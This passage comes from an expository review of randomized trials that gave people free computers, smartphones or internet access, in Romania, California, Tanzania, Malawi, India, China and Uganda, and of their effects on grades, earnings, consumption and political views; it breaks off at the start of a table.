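The most natural explanation is that time at the computer replaced time on schoolwork, which grades depend on. Any use of a computer, including playing games, still teaches a child how to operate one, and some games may also exercise the spatial skills that Raven's test partly measures.

The direct evidence for this explanation is fairly weak. The voucher cut the share of children who did at least an hour of homework a day by about 10 percentage points according to the children and about 1 point according to their parents, and neither estimate is statistically significant. Parents also reported a 9-point fall in the share who read for pleasure every day, but only 5% of children in the survey read that much, so lost reading can hardly explain most of the fall in grades. Some of the new computer time also seems to have replaced television, which should have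 done little harm.

The Lima experiments only partly fit the explanation. Teachers there also saw less effort from children who had laptops at home, but achievement did not measurably fall. The Romanian computers were ordinary PCs that could run commercial games, which may have made them more distracting than the XO laptops in Lima. J-PAL's *Impact of Home Computers on the Academic Achievement of Low-Income Children* suggests novelty as another possible reason why grades fell in Romania but not in a later Californian trial.

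Parents may be able to limit the harm to grades by setting rules about homework. About a third of the children had parents who did. The voucher lowered these children's grades by 0.23 points in Romanian and 0.08 in English, compared with 0.44 and 0.42 for children without such rules. The difference between the groups in mathematics was smaller and could be due to chance. Children with homework rules gained just as much in computer skills.

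Rules about computer use seemed to work less well. In families with these rules, the voucher hardly increased children's computer time, their computer skills improved less, and their grades fell as much as other children's. Malamud and Pop-Eleches suggest that encouraging homework may work better than restricting the computer. But among families without a voucher, children with computer rules used computers four hours a week more than children without them, probably because parents make such rules only once there is a computer in the house. If many families with rules already had a computer, the voucher changed little for them, and we can learn little about rules from the comparison. Lost time also cannot easily explain why grades fell in families where computer time barely rose.

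Parents who set rules differ from parents who do not, and the survey asked about rules only after the vouchers had gone out. Malamud (2019), in *The Effect of Home Computers and the Internet on Children's Human Capital*, calls the findings on rules "merely speculative". He and two colleagues later tested supervision directly in Chile, sending text messages for 14 weeks to about 7,700 parents whose children had received free computers and a year of free internet. When the messages told parents how much their child had downloaded, internet use fell by 6 to 10%, and it stayed lower after the messages stopped. Offering parents help with parental-control software made no difference. Knowing what a child was doing evidently helped these parents more than a technical lock. The results Malamud reports cover internet use, not grades.

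Little is known about what became of the Romanian children. In 2009 the researchers also interviewed 647 families who had applied in 2005. By then the winners were only 17 percentage points more likely than the losers to own a computer, since losers could apply again in later years. The winners' children had slightly lower grades, but the estimated fall of 0.2 points in mathematics had a margin of error of almost half a point either way. Nobody seems to have followed the recipients into university or work, and in 2019 Malamud listed the effect of home technology on later life as an open question.

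### Political credit for the vouchers

The Social Democrats, who governed Romania in 2004, proposed the program, and parliament adopted it unanimously. The government announced the first winners less than two months before that year's national elections. Most winners were poor and rural, like the party's traditional voters. The Social Democrats narrowly lost anyway. The mostly center-right coalition that replaced them kept the program and expanded it from 25,051 vouchers in 2004 to 38,379 in 2007. Because the Social Democrats had created the program but their rivals were running it in 2005, researchers could see which of them the recipients credited.

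In the summer of 2007, Gallup interviewed 852 people in the counties of Vâlcea and Covasna who had applied in 2005, about half of whom had won a voucher. The interviewers did not mention the voucher until the end, so that it would not influence the other answers. The voucher was worth more than three months' income to a family of four at the 2005 income cutoff of about $17 a month per person.

Almost two years after receiving the voucher, winners near the cutoff were 26 percentage points more likely than losers to say they would vote in the next election. They were also 16 points more likely to say they would vote for one of the governing parties, a result just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. Support for the Social Democrats was 2 points higher among winners, a difference that could easily be chance. Recipients appear to have credited whoever was in office when they received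 the voucher.

These estimates are less certain than their size suggests. In the sample as a whole, 73% of winners and 72% of losers intended to vote, and slightly fewer winners than losers favored the governing parties. The effects appear only after adjusting for how political intentions change with income, so they depend on modeling that relationship correctly. In narrower income bands, the estimated gain is 11 to 20 points for voting and 13 to 22 points for the governing parties, but none of these estimates is statistically significant. Some people who say they will vote may also not do so.

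The gain in trust is more robust. Winners rated their trust in local government about 1 point higher on a ten-point scale. In the narrowest bands, the estimate rises to about 2 points and remains statistically significant. Their trust in the central government, parliament, political parties and both prime ministers involved did not change.

The gap in support could also have come from resentment among the losers. To check, Pop-Eleches and Pop-Eleches used a national survey of 2,000 adults to predict how people of the same age, education, ethnicity and place as the winners and losers would vote. Losers supported the governing parties about as much as predicted, and winners supported them more. The prediction is rough, but the comparison suggests that the vouchers increased support among winners and that missing out did not reduce it among losers.

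### Gratitude, information or good government

Only about 5% of the respondents had internet access, and winners were no more likely to have it than losers, which is evidence against the idea that computer owners became more politically active because they were better informed. The political effect in Romania may have had nothing to do with computers, since plain cash has had a similar effect on support for the government. Pop-Eleches and Pop-Eleches cite a Uruguayan program whose recipients expressed 11 to 14% more support for the government.

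The results don't support the alternative explanation that recipients concluded the government was competent. Recipients rated its performance slightly lower, by an amount that could be chance, and were no more inclined to agree that most politicians do their job well.

Winners' view of politicians' motives did improve. They were less likely to believe that most politicians get rich by misusing public office or do not care about people like them. Gratitude could explain this, and so could a reasoned judgment that a government that helps poor families buy computers probably cares about the poor. The survey does not cleanly separate the two. Winners were 8 points more likely to name a governing party as the one most concerned about the poor, which favors the second explanation, but that result is not statistically significant.

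Whom recipients credited suggests gratitude more than a judgment of policy. People judging the policy would have had reason to credit the Social Democrats, who proposed the vouchers, or the national institutions that approved and paid for them, but recipients gave extra trust only to local government. Pop-Eleches and Pop-Eleches attribute this to local government's role in administering the program, yet the law assigns that work to schools and school inspectorates and gives mayors and town councils no part in it. Recipients may have thanked the public authority they knew best.

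In towns run by one of the national governing parties, winning a voucher raised support for the coalition by about 21 points. In other towns, the gain was about 6 points and not statistically significant. Local officials may have told recipients to credit the coalition for the voucher, or reminded them later, but the difference between the two kinds of town is itself uncertain.

### What the government gained

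Evaluations of giveaways usually measure only the effects on recipients. In Romania, the government also gained politically, and that gain did not depend on the computers helping children at school. A government could therefore benefit politically from a program that lowered grades.

The recipients may also have gained some power. If poor families vote more, politicians have more reason to compete for their support, and the new coalition did expand a program aimed at its opponents' core voters. The rules also gave officials little chance to reward loyalty or punish dissent, because each family could receive only one voucher, income decided who got it, and nobody knew the cutoff until the applications were in. A company that offers free AI can usually withdraw it at any time, which gives the company more of a hold over people who come to rely on it.

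The spending and the gain in votes were both small. If two adults in each of the 27,555 families that received vouchers in 2005 had responded like the people near the cutoff, the coalition would have gained about 8,500 intended votes in a country of more than 20 million people, at a cost of roughly 650 euros per intended vote.

Later governments let the program shrink. The law called for the income ceiling to rise with prices every year, but Obiectiv's *Guvernul a aprobat continuarea Programului "Euro 200"* (2017) still gives the original ceiling of 150 lei per family member. The ceiling is now 500 lei and the voucher is still worth 200 euros, according to the current text of Guvernul României's *Norme metodologice din 13 august 2004* (2004). When applicants have equal incomes, the ministry now favors pupils with better grades and fewer unexcused absences. Tribuna Învățământului's *Calculatoare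 pentru elevi și studenți, în cadrul Programului Euro 200* reports that the ministry selected almost 2,000 pupils in 2024, about a twentieth of the number of families who received vouchers in 2007.

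## California and Tanzania: free devices and later income

Free computers taught children in Peru and Romania to use a computer, which might later help them earn more. But nobody seems to have tracked the Romanian children into employment, and the income gain among poorer households in Uruguay is open to doubt. Randomized trials in California and Tanzania give better evidence on whether free devices make their owners better off. In California, home computers had no measurable effect on schoolchildren's grades or college students' later earnings, but in Tanzania, giving women smartphones raised household consumption by a fifth.

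### Home computers for schoolchildren

For *Experimental Evidence on the Effects of Home Computers on Academic Achievement* (2013), Fairlie and Robinson surveyed 7,337 pupils at 15 schools in California's Central Valley and found that 24% had no computer at home. Of the 1,636 pupils who qualified for the trial, 1,123 returned a consent form, nearly all in grades 6 to 8 and the rest in grades 9 and 10. The researchers drew lots within each school and gave 559 of these pupils a computer in late fall. School principals worried about fairness, so the other 564 got theirs at the end of the school year, after the study period.

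The computers were refurbished PCs worth $400 to $500, with Microsoft Office installed. The researchers offered no training because they wanted to measure the effect of the computer alone. Families who wanted an internet connection had to pay for it.

At the end of the year, 81% of the pupils offered a computer said they had one at home, against 26% of the comparison group, and 42% had internet access, against 17%. Pupils offered a computer used computers for 2.5 hours a week more than the comparison group, which averaged 4.2 hours. Schoolwork and games each accounted for about 0.8 hours of the increase, social networking for 0.6 and email for 0.4. The computers may also have led a few more pupils to join a social network. The share with a page was 7 percentage points above the comparison group's 53%, but this difference is significant only at the 10% level.

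None of this changed how the pupils did at school. Their grades averaged 0.02 points lower on a four-point scale, where the step from a B to a B+ is 0.33 points. The researchers could rule out a gain of more than 0.06 points or a loss of more than 0.10. On the state's standardized tests, pupils offered a computer scored 0.05 SD lower in English and 0.06 SD lower in mathematics. Both differences could easily be chance, and the researchers could rule out gains larger than about 0.05 SD in either subject. Absences, late arrivals and credits earned also barely differed. Fairlie and Robinson found no sign that strong pupils gained while weak ones lost, or that a curfew or rules about television made a difference.

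These limits apply to the offer of a computer. Because a quarter of the comparison group had obtained one by the end of the year, Fairlie and Robinson estimate that the effect of having a computer would be about twice that of the offer. The computer itself could therefore still produce a gain of up to about 0.1 SD. The pupils had also owned their computers for only about half a year, and the trial could not continue once the comparison group received theirs.

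More surprisingly, pupils offered a computer were no more likely than the comparison group to say they could download a file, email one or do four other basic tasks. Better computer skills had been the clearest gain in Peru and Romania, and there was room for improvement here too, since only about half of the comparison group said they could download or email a file.

One reason may be that the pupils already had computers to use elsewhere. The comparison group spent 4.2 hours a week on a computer, including only 0.8 at home, 1.6 at school and 1.9 in other places, such as libraries and the homes of friends and relatives. The free computers gave pupils more computer time, much of which they spent on games and social networks.

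The pupils also did little homework that a computer could improve. The comparison group spent 2.6 hours a week on homework, and pupils offered a computer spent about the same, although they did more of their schoolwork on one. Presumably they typed some of what they would otherwise have written by hand. J-PAL contrasts this with Romania, where few children used their new computers for homework. This difference may help explain why grades fell in Romania but held steady in California.

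### A computer for community college students

Fairlie had already run a smaller trial with adults at Butte College, a community college in Northern California. Community colleges are public and offer two-year degrees and job training, and many of their students later transfer to a university. In fall 2006, the college wrote to 1,042 new students who were receiving financial aid, and 286 applied for a free computer. A random draw selected 141 of them to get one. The applicants were 25 years old on average, more than half had a job, and most lived in households with incomes below $20,000.

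*The Effects of Home Computers on Educational Outcomes* (Fairlie and London, 2012) used the college's records to compare the two groups over the next year and a half.

| Outcome | Not offered a computer | Offered a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Courses passed with a satisfactory grade | 80.7% | 82.6% |
| Courses taken for a letter grade | 91.1% | 95.1% |
| Courses that count toward a state university degree | 74.0% | 80.3% |
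| Students who earned a degree or certificate | 15.9% | 18.4% |

Fairlie and London combined the four outcomes into an index, and students offered a computer scored 0.14 SD higher on it than the other students, or 0.10 to 0.12 SD higher after adjusting for their backgrounds. This gain is modest, and it is weak evidence of how much more the students learned. The difference in the index is statistically significant mainly because students offered a computer chose different courses, taking more for a letter grade and more that a university would accept for credit. The differences in passing courses and finishing a degree could be due to chance.

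Some evidence suggests that students who lived far from campus or had jobs gained more from having a home computer. These students would find it hardest to use the college's own computers, and a quarter of all students reported having to wait for one. If the pattern is real, home computers helped most when students had the least access to other computers. But the study included only 286 students, so differences between smaller groups of them could easily be due to chance.

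### Seven years of earnings records

The Butte College trial is unusual because researchers could later find out what the students earned. Fairlie and Bahr (2018), in *The effects of computers and acquired skills on earnings*, matched all 286 participants to California's unemployment insurance records, which covered 28 quarters from 2007 to 2013. Using these records avoids a common problem with long follow-up surveys, where the people who answer years later may differ from those who don't.

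The computers apparently improved the students' skills. In 2008, two-thirds of those offered a computer rated their computer skills as very good or excellent, compared with half of the comparison group. But they did not earn more later. Over the seven years, they averaged $2,640 a quarter, while the comparison group averaged $2,808. After adjusting for the students' backgrounds, those offered a computer earned $254 less a quarter, with a 95% confidence interval from $937 less to $429 more. The two groups were about equally likely to have a job. The students offered a computer were also no more likely to be enrolled in college, so longer study cannot explain the lack of a gain.

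The interval is wide enough to include both a gain of 15%, which would be an excellent return on a refurbished PC, and a loss of a third. With so few participants and such variable earnings, the trial had only about a one-in-eight chance of detecting a true gain of 10% and about a one-in-three chance of detecting one of 20%. The trial is therefore evidence against a large benefit but provides almost no evidence on whether there was a small one.

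Two other features of the trial could hide a benefit. Many students in the comparison group probably bought computers later, so the long-term results measure the value of getting one early. The state's records also leave out self-employment, so they would not show income from a business that a student used the computer to start, although only about 4% of comparable Californians worked for themselves.

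The trial casts doubt on claims that home computers raise earnings a great deal. Fairlie and Bahr analyzed a national survey from 2011 and found that computer owners earned about $1,200 a quarter more than people of the same age, education and background without a computer. Among young adults with some college education, who most resemble the students in the trial, the gap was between about $700 and $950. Even the smallest of these figures is well above $429, the top of the trial's range. The survey gaps are probably larger because, as with grades in Romania, people who buy computers differ in other ways from those who don't.

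### Smartphones for women in Tanzania

Philip Roessler, a political scientist at the College of William and Mary, and his colleagues gave phones to Tanzanian women who did not own one. In the World Economic Forum's *How mobile phones are closing the gender gap in Tanzania* (2015), Roessler named cost as the main reason women there lacked phones. Another reason was that poor families in traditional rural areas often shared a phone that the man controlled, and these male "phone gatekeepers" decided whether a woman needed her own.

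After two smaller studies, the team began a trial with 2,000 women. According to a University of Oxford seminar announcement, the researchers chose at random who received a basic phone and who received a smartphone. They also planned to give another group cash, to separate the effect of a phone from the effect of receiving something valuable.

*The economic impact of mobile phone ownership* (Roessler et al., 2021) reports that over thirteen months, the smartphones raised annual consumption per household member by 20% compared with households that received nothing. Consumption is the food, goods and services a household uses, and it is a common measure of living standards where few people earn a regular wage. A 20% rise is large for a single gift. A later trial registration by members of the same team, *An Experimental Analysis of the Economic Impact of Women's Smartphone Ownership* (Bhattacharya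 et al., 2024), puts the benefits at more than twice the cost. The women could not have gained that much just by selling the phones and spending the money, because a sale would have brought in at most about what the phone cost.

The gain came even though only 34% of the women given a smartphone still had it at the end of the trial. Roessler and his colleagues conclude that these losses reduced the gain, and that the gain came through women's own control and use of the phones. The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker than for the 20% gain, because the trial randomly assigned who received a smartphone, but not who kept it. A woman who kept her phone may have had a more supportive husband or a more secure income, and either could have raised her household's consumption anyway.

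### The same money in cash

A phone is also a valuable asset, so its effect has to be compared with that of an equally valuable gift. *Smartphone Ownership, Economic Empowerment and Women's Property Rights* (Roessler, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial that made this comparison among 1,500 women in Blantyre, Malawi. None of the women owned a phone, and only 30% of their households had one.

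BIGD's *Closing the Mobile Gender Gap*, which the researchers wrote for a Bangladeshi institute, describes the four groups. One group of 300 women received nothing, and another 400 women received $70 in cash, the price of the smartphone. A third group of 400 received the smartphone, a certificate of ownership and a lesson in using the phone, including how to store and send money with it through a mobile money service. The last 400 received the same package, but their husbands attended too, and the trainers encouraged the men to respect their wives' ownership of the phone. Everyone who received cash or a phone also had training about women's control of household assets.

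After nine months, the smartphones and the cash had similar positive effects on household consumption, according to BIGD. A poor household may gain a great deal from a smartphone, but about as much from the money. If so, the phone's effect on living standards in Tanzania is better evidence of how poor the recipients were than of what phones can do.

The phones improved women's digital skills much more than the cash did. Almost three years after the trial began, women given smartphones scored 0.46 SD higher than the comparison group, and 0.40 SD higher than the women given cash, on an index of what they did with phones, such as making calls, going online and earning income. They also used mobile money more, by 0.34 SD relative to the comparison group and 0.24 SD relative to the cash group. The researchers measured this partly by offering a real choice between cash and a mobile money payment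 of equal or greater value, which is harder to exaggerate than a survey answer. The cash group had no lesson in using a phone, so these gains may be due as much to the teaching as to the device.

The researchers had predicted that including husbands would help women most, but women who came alone gained more skills. The two groups were about equally likely to still have their phones, so access does not explain the difference. The researchers suggest that women learned more confidently without a husband there whom everyone saw as the expert. The gap between wives' and husbands' digital skills narrowed when women trained alone and stayed the same when couples trained together. It widened when women received cash, because the men gained most of the new skills.

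After 32 months, nearly three-quarters of the women no longer had the phone they were given, and about half had no phone at all. Few had sold the phone; usually its battery had failed, water had damaged it, or it had broken. Women without a working phone had weaker digital skills.

### Two million phones in Chhattisgarh

In 2018 the Indian state of Chhattisgarh ran a far larger giveaway, handing out more than 2 million smartphones to rural women, one per household, with a gigabyte of free data a month for six months. It also had new towers built so that every eligible village had mobile internet. *Hold the Phone* (Barboni, Bhatacharya and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the program a few weeks after the phones arrived and again almost five years later.

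For the early evaluation, interviewers spoke with 1,696 women and their husbands in 212 villages around the state capital. They visited each village either shortly before or shortly after its phones arrived, and the choice was random. The visits were only weeks apart, so little else is likely to have changed between them.

Before the phones arrived, 5% of the women and 21% of their husbands owned a smartphone. Afterward, 98% of the women said they had received one from the program, but only about 61% said they owned one. The share of husbands who owned one had risen to 38%. Nearly every household now had a smartphone, so most of the missing phones had probably gone to relatives. About a third of the women still owned no phone of any kind.

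Women had become more likely than men to own a smartphone, but they had fallen further behind in using one. Men's use of functions such as WhatsApp, photography and mobile internet rose by 0.35 standard deviations, while women's rose by 0.19. Men also became more likely to think a phone is more useful to a man than to a woman. Barboni and colleagues suspect that some men took this view to justify keeping the phone. But the share of men who accepted that a married woman could use a phone whenever she wanted rose slightly, from 22% to 28%.

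The later evaluation used a regression discontinuity in village population. A cluster of villages qualified for the program if its largest village had at least 1,000 people in the 2011 census. In 2023, the researchers surveyed more than 20,000 people in clusters whose largest village had between 900 and 1,099 people.

By then only about 5% of households in the eligible areas still had a program phone, and nearly all of those that no longer had theirs said it had broken. Mobile downloads were still 17% faster in the eligible areas because of the towers. But 84% of households in the ineligible areas now had a smartphone too, and the program had no lasting effect on whether households owned one. Only 23% of women used a phone of their own, with or without the program. When a woman's free phone broke, most families seem not to have bought her another.

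The program did not raise earnings for men or women. Men in eligible areas were a little over 1 percentage point more likely to have a salaried job, while women did somewhat less paid work. If these shifts are real, the giveaway left women further behind men. But Barboni and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and a few of the many outcomes they tested would differ by chance. Wages and the ease of finding work, as village informants described them, did not clearly change.

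The later survey measures only whether getting a phone early had a lasting effect, because the comparison households bought phones within a few years. The results therefore do not show that a smartphone is useless to a poor household. The average may also hide benefits in remote places where people would otherwise have waited much longer for phones and a signal. Barboni and colleagues plan to study this possibility. The state government does not seem to have gained much either. It had loaded the phones with apps about its work but lost the election soon after.

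### Why the results differ

The most convincing explanation for the contrast between California and Tanzania is the access people already had. Californian pupils and students could use computers at school, in libraries or at friends' homes, so a free one added convenience. The Tanzanian women had no phone of their own, and those who borrowed their husband's needed his permission. Other trials fit this explanation. In Lima, free home internet partly replaced visits to internet cafés, and in Chhattisgarh the advantage in smartphone ownership disappeared once other households bought phones.

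The phones may also have helped because people can use them directly to trade and handle money. Heath and Riley (2024), in *Digital Financial Services and Women's Empowerment*, separately tested the value of mobile payments with 152 groups of women borrowers in Tanzania, randomly assigning some groups to repay their loans by mobile money instead of cash. Women in those groups also began using mobile money for other transactions, gained more control over their finances and had more say at home. Their spending shifted toward things they probably preferred.

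But payments alone would not justify the cost of a smartphone. J-PAL's *The Impact of Encouraging Mobile Money Use on Women's Empowerment in Tanzania* notes that mobile money works on a basic phone without internet access. In Malawi, women with smartphones used mobile money more than women given cash, yet at nine months their households were not consuming more. Payments may improve a woman's position within her household more than they raise its total consumption. A woman gets this benefit only if she uses the phone to pay. In the areas of Chhattisgarh that were ineligible for free phones, 28% of men but only about 5% of women had used a payment app in the past year, and the free phones did not change this.

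Age is a weaker explanation. Adults can use a tool at work immediately, while schoolchildren wait years for any effect on their earnings. But the students at Butte College were adults, most of them already working, and their earnings did not measurably rise. The kind of work may matter more. Fairlie and Bahr suggest that employers may train their staff in whatever technology a job requires, in which case already having better computer skills would earn an employee little. A woman who sells goods for herself, by contrast, keeps whatever extra she makes by finding a better price or another customer.

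## China, Tanzania and Uganda: free access and political participation

To gain more influence over how they are governed, people usually need to know what their government is doing, act on it, and get the attention of someone in office. Higher income alone does not give them that influence. Researchers in China, Tanzania and Uganda have tested whether free or cheap access helps with these steps. Access often changed what people believed but rarely made them more politically active, and a cheap way to write to politicians did little to make politicians answer.

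### Uncensored internet for students in Beijing

China's government blocks many foreign websites, including Google, Facebook and the New York Times, with a system known as the Great Firewall. Software that gets around the blocks was easy to buy in the mid-2010s, but only about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly paid for it. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) tested the effect of giving students this software for free.

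Chen and Yang (2018) describe the trial at length in an earlier draft. It began with 1,807 undergraduates at two universities in Beijing, most of them at one of the most selective in the country. The researchers set aside 331 who already used such software and divided the other 1,476 at random. Of these, 313 received only the software, 650 received the software and encouragement to read foreign news, 328 received only the encouragement, and 185 received neither.

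The software normally cost $25 a month, worked on phones and computers, and took less than a minute to set up. The students had it for 18 months from December 2015, but the encouragement lasted only the first four. For two months, they received newsletters with introductions to blocked news sites and examples of how these sites covered sensitive events differently from Chinese ones. For the next two, the researchers ran four quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer, which students could find on the front page of the New York Times' Chinese edition.

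Of the students who got the software without encouragement, only 55% activated it. The researchers also gave some students a subscription to a Chinese video service, and 86% of them activated it within a week, so students were not simply ignoring free offers. More than a quarter of the students who activated the software then made little use of it, and fewer than 5% of the active users regularly read foreign news. Together, these shares mean that at most about 2% of the students offered free access to foreign news became regular readers.

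The active users spent about 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, including 17 on Google's services and between 7 and 9 each on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. The researchers could not see what students read on these sites, so some may have come across political news there. But the students probably weren't looking for it, because they spent no more time on foreign sites in weeks with more censored news.

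### A short push with a lasting effect

Encouragement raised the share of students who activated the software by 14 percentage points. The newsletters alone hardly changed what students read. Once the quizzes began, students who had activated the software spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the New York Times.

They kept reading after the payments stopped. Over the following year, students offered both the software and the encouragement spent 3.4 minutes a week more on the site than students offered only the software. This comparison includes students who never activated the software. The difference is small, but even paying subscribers in the United States averaged only about 13 minutes a week. The students also read more when there was more censored news. In the week when newspapers published the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore companies, their reading time was more than double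 its average.

When the free subscription ended, 23% of the encouraged students paid $4.50 a month to renew it, while less than 1% of the comparison group bought a subscription. Including students who planned to buy another tool, 52% of the encouraged group were likely to keep their access. About 21% of the students who had received only the software intended to keep it, presumably for Google, social media and entertainment, so interest in news explains only part of the demand.

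Ignorance was not the main reason the students had not wanted foreign news before, since nearly all of them knew that the government censored the internet, and the newsletters told them which sites to visit. Fear was probably not the main reason either, because $2.50 is little compensation for a serious political risk. Most of the students who used the software also visited pornographic sites with it, although they knew it logged their browsing.

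Chen and Yang think that the students underestimated what foreign news could add. A student who expects a foreign newspaper to repeat the domestic ones has no reason to open it, so never learns that it differs. The quizzes paid students to look. Afterward, these students trusted foreign outlets more and domestic outlets less, and expected to learn more from foreign reports.

The quizzes may also have created a habit or got students past the one-time effort of starting, and Chen and Yang acknowledge that their trial cannot rule out these explanations. The explanation affects how long a similar program would need to run. If students mainly needed to discover that the news was useful, one or two good experiences might be enough, but a habit would take longer to build. The newsletters told students where to look and had little effect, which suggests that telling people is not enough, although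 Yang concludes in an article from the American Economic Association that "we need to tell people where to look."

### More critical, but not more active

By the end of the trial, the encouraged students knew more about censored events. They averaged 0.9 more correct answers on seven questions about recent censored events, but did no better on events that Chinese media had covered. They were also 42% more likely to have heard of protests in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan over the previous decade. Almost nobody in any group said they had heard of a protest that the researchers had invented, so the students were not just claiming to know more.

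Their opinion of the government fell. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated their trust in the central government 1.6 points lower than students who had not been reading foreign news, and their satisfaction with its economic and political performance about 1.3 points lower. Students might hide such views from a researcher, so at the start of the trial Chen and Yang compared two ways of asking. They asked some students directly whether they completely trusted the central government. They gave others a list of statements, including one about this trust, and asked only how many they agreed with, which concealed their answer to any single statement. With both methods, about 69% did not completely trust the government, which suggests that students answered honestly.

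More information did not always make the students' beliefs more accurate. The encouraged students became more pessimistic about China's economy and more optimistic about America's. Their forecasts of American growth moved further from the actual figure, and their forecasts for the Shanghai stock market were slightly too low.

The encouraged students talked about politics more, but they were no more likely to report joining protests or voting for representatives in the local People's Congress. The clearest change was in the share who planned to apply to graduate schools abroad, which was about 21% among the other students and 13.5 percentage points higher among the encouraged students. Knowing more may have helped them decide where to live, but it did not give them more influence over the government, which they had come to distrust.

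The effects were larger for students from poorer families and for those whose parents were not members of the Communist Party. These students probably had fewer other ways to learn about censored events. The researchers compared many subgroups, so some of these differences could be due to chance, but there was no sign that privileged students gained the most once everyone had a reason to read.

When a student learned about an event from foreign news, each roommate also became about 13 percentage points more likely to know about it. Chen and Yang used this figure to simulate giving the software to every student at these universities. The share who could answer a question about the Panama Papers would rise by only 3 percentage points, to about 68%. If every student also received the encouragement, it would reach 98%. The simulation assumes that the government would not react, but it probably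 would if whole universities began reading blocked newspapers. The simulation also describes elite students in the capital, who may be more curious than other Chinese citizens but have more to lose from political change.

### Internet time before an election in Tanzania

A trial in Tanzania found that free internet access could even reduce political participation. Before the 2010 presidential election, the political scientist Catie Snow Bailard recruited people at schools, markets, hair salons and the main bus station in the town of Morogoro, and randomly chose some to receive 75 hours of free time at an internet café. She describes the results in *Internet Cynics and Enthusiasts Both Have it Right* (The Monkey Cage, 2011).

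People who received internet time were 15 percentage points less likely than the comparison group to believe the election had been fair and impartial, and 12 points more likely to think officials had conducted the recount unfairly. Their doubts had some basis, since election monitors had reported missing names at polling stations and unequal campaign spending. But they were 11 points less likely to vote.

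Bailard suggests that people who learned about abuses concluded that their votes did not matter. This is plausible, but the trial cannot confirm it. Random assignment can show that internet access caused both the distrust and the lower turnout, but not that the distrust lowered turnout. Time online might also have kept people away from rallies or from friends who would have urged them to vote.

Unlike the students in Beijing, the Tanzanians seem to have looked for news without being paid to. In another article, *The Political Relevance of the Internet in Developing Countries* (The Monkey Cage, 2011), Bailard reports that 61% of participants said they mostly looked for information and news, and more than a third followed the election online at least sometimes. Only 13% said they mostly looked for entertainment. These figures are self-reported, whereas Chen and Yang had browsing records, and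 people may exaggerate their interest in news when a researcher asks. But many of the Tanzanians had never had easy access to so much information, so they may also have valued it more.

Bailard ran a similar trial in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Internet users there became less satisfied with their country's democracy, and those whose satisfaction fell also became more willing to consider other forms of government. Accurate criticism of a bad democracy can evidently weaken support for democracy itself.

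### Free newspapers that favored the government

The content of a free source can matter more than access to it. Rahmani (2026), in *The Effects of Independent Media Under Self-Censorship*, worked with a Tanzanian app that sells digital copies of 31 newspapers. In Dar es Salaam, 140 participants received, at random, either a month of unlimited newspapers or a subscription to a farming magazine without political content.

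People given the newspapers read about 16 more issues a month than the comparison group. Three-quarters of their downloads were political news from papers the state does not control, and only 8% were entertainment. After three weeks they knew more about politics, including the details of an election reform bill. But they also became more favorable to the ruling party's positions. They were more satisfied with its proposed reforms, which the opposition considered superficial, and with its response to floods.

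Rahmani attributes this to self-censorship. The government had suspended several news outlets in the preceding years. It suspended *The Citizen*, a leading independent newspaper, for a week in 2019. Before the suspension, the paper published more negative than positive articles about the government in an average month, and afterward it published more positive ones. The shift in opinion was strongest among people who usually got their news from blogs and social media, which were more critical than the newspapers. The free newspapers apparently replaced those sources for them.

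The trial is small and covers one month in a city where many people oppose the ruling party. The same newspapers might have made readers more critical in a place where people otherwise hear only state media. Still, the readers in this trial learned true facts and moved closer to the government's view of those facts, which shows why a gain in political knowledge is a poor measure of independence.

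### Social media in Uganda

Uganda's government made access more expensive by taxing social media use. *Taxing dissent* (2019) estimates the effect by comparing Uganda with a weighted combination of places chosen to resemble it before the tax. The number of Twitter users who shared their location fell by 13%, with a larger fall among poorer and less frequent users. Yet tweets about collective action rose by 31%, and observed protests rose by 47%. Anger at the tax may explain part of the increase, and the comparison cannot rule out the effects of other events in Uganda at the time.

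Jeremy Bowles, John Marshall and Pia Raffler instead made social media cheaper. They paid participants' social media tax for three months and gave them mobile data, according to *Social media in Uganda* (2021), the registration of their trial. The trial involved 1,389 people and took place around Uganda's 2021 election, which President Yoweri Museveni's National Resistance Movement (NRM) won.

J-PAL's *The Impact of Social Media Access on Political Support in Uganda* reports that initial NRM supporters became less likely to say they would vote for the party in future, by 0.26 points on a 0-to-5 scale. The change was concentrated among those who had trusted the party most. They did not become measurably more open to voting for the opposition.

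They also knew no more about current events than before. J-PAL's summary suggests that seeing criticism of the government changed their minds, which could happen without their learning new facts. Social media therefore had almost the opposite effect to Rahmani's newspapers, which increased both people's knowledge and their support for the government. In Uganda, access made some people less loyal to the ruling party, but the opposition did not measurably benefit.

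Voters may need information about the alternatives before they will consider them. For *Closing the Gap*, Platas and Raffler (2020) recorded interviews with candidates from all competing parties in Uganda's 2016 parliamentary election and showed the videos in randomly selected villages. Voters had known less about opposition candidates than about those of the ruling party. The videos narrowed that gap, and viewers' opinions of the opposition improved. The researchers provided much more than access, because they chose the relevant information, included every party and brought the videos to the villages.

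### Text messages to members of parliament

People can also use a phone to tell politicians what they want. This matters in Uganda, where many people live far from their representatives and reaching one usually takes money and time. In a survey by Grossman, Humphreys and Sacramone-Lutz (2014), only 48% of people owned a phone, but 86% could get hold of one for an important call. Their paper, *I wld like u WMP to extend electricity 2 our village*, takes its title from a voter's text message to their woman member of parliament (MP).

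In 2011, interviewers offered 3,790 people from all of Uganda's 238 constituencies the chance to text their MP. The researchers randomly set the price of a message at the normal 100 shillings (about 5 US cents), half that, or nothing. They received valid messages from about 4.5% of these people, similar to the share who had joined a protest in the past year. At that rate, a national system would have brought in about a million messages.

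The researchers mainly wanted to know who sent messages. They classed people as marginalized if they scored high on an index that combined poverty, living in a remote place, being female, and differing from their MP in sex or ethnicity. Marginalized people sent 54% of the messages, but made up only 38% of an equally large group of the people most active in politics through activities such as meetings, rallies and party membership. Texting therefore seemed to give a voice to people MPs seldom heard from.

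Making messages free raised the response rate from 4.1% to 5.8%, while halving the price made no difference. But free messages did not raise the proportion of senders who were marginalized, which was 51% when messages were free and 56% at full price, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suspect that better-connected people were at least as sensitive to price because they had other ways to reach their MP.

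Uganda's parliament then set up a national service called uSpeak. *Information Technology and Political Engagement* (Grossman, Humphreys and Sacramone-Lutz, 2020) evaluated it. A public lottery chose which of 186 volunteering MPs would take part. Those chosen received training and access to a website where they could read, sort and answer messages. For six months, local radio stations ran two short advertisements a day, in 19 languages, across an area with about 10 million voters.

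| | Trial in 2011 | National service |
|---|---|---|
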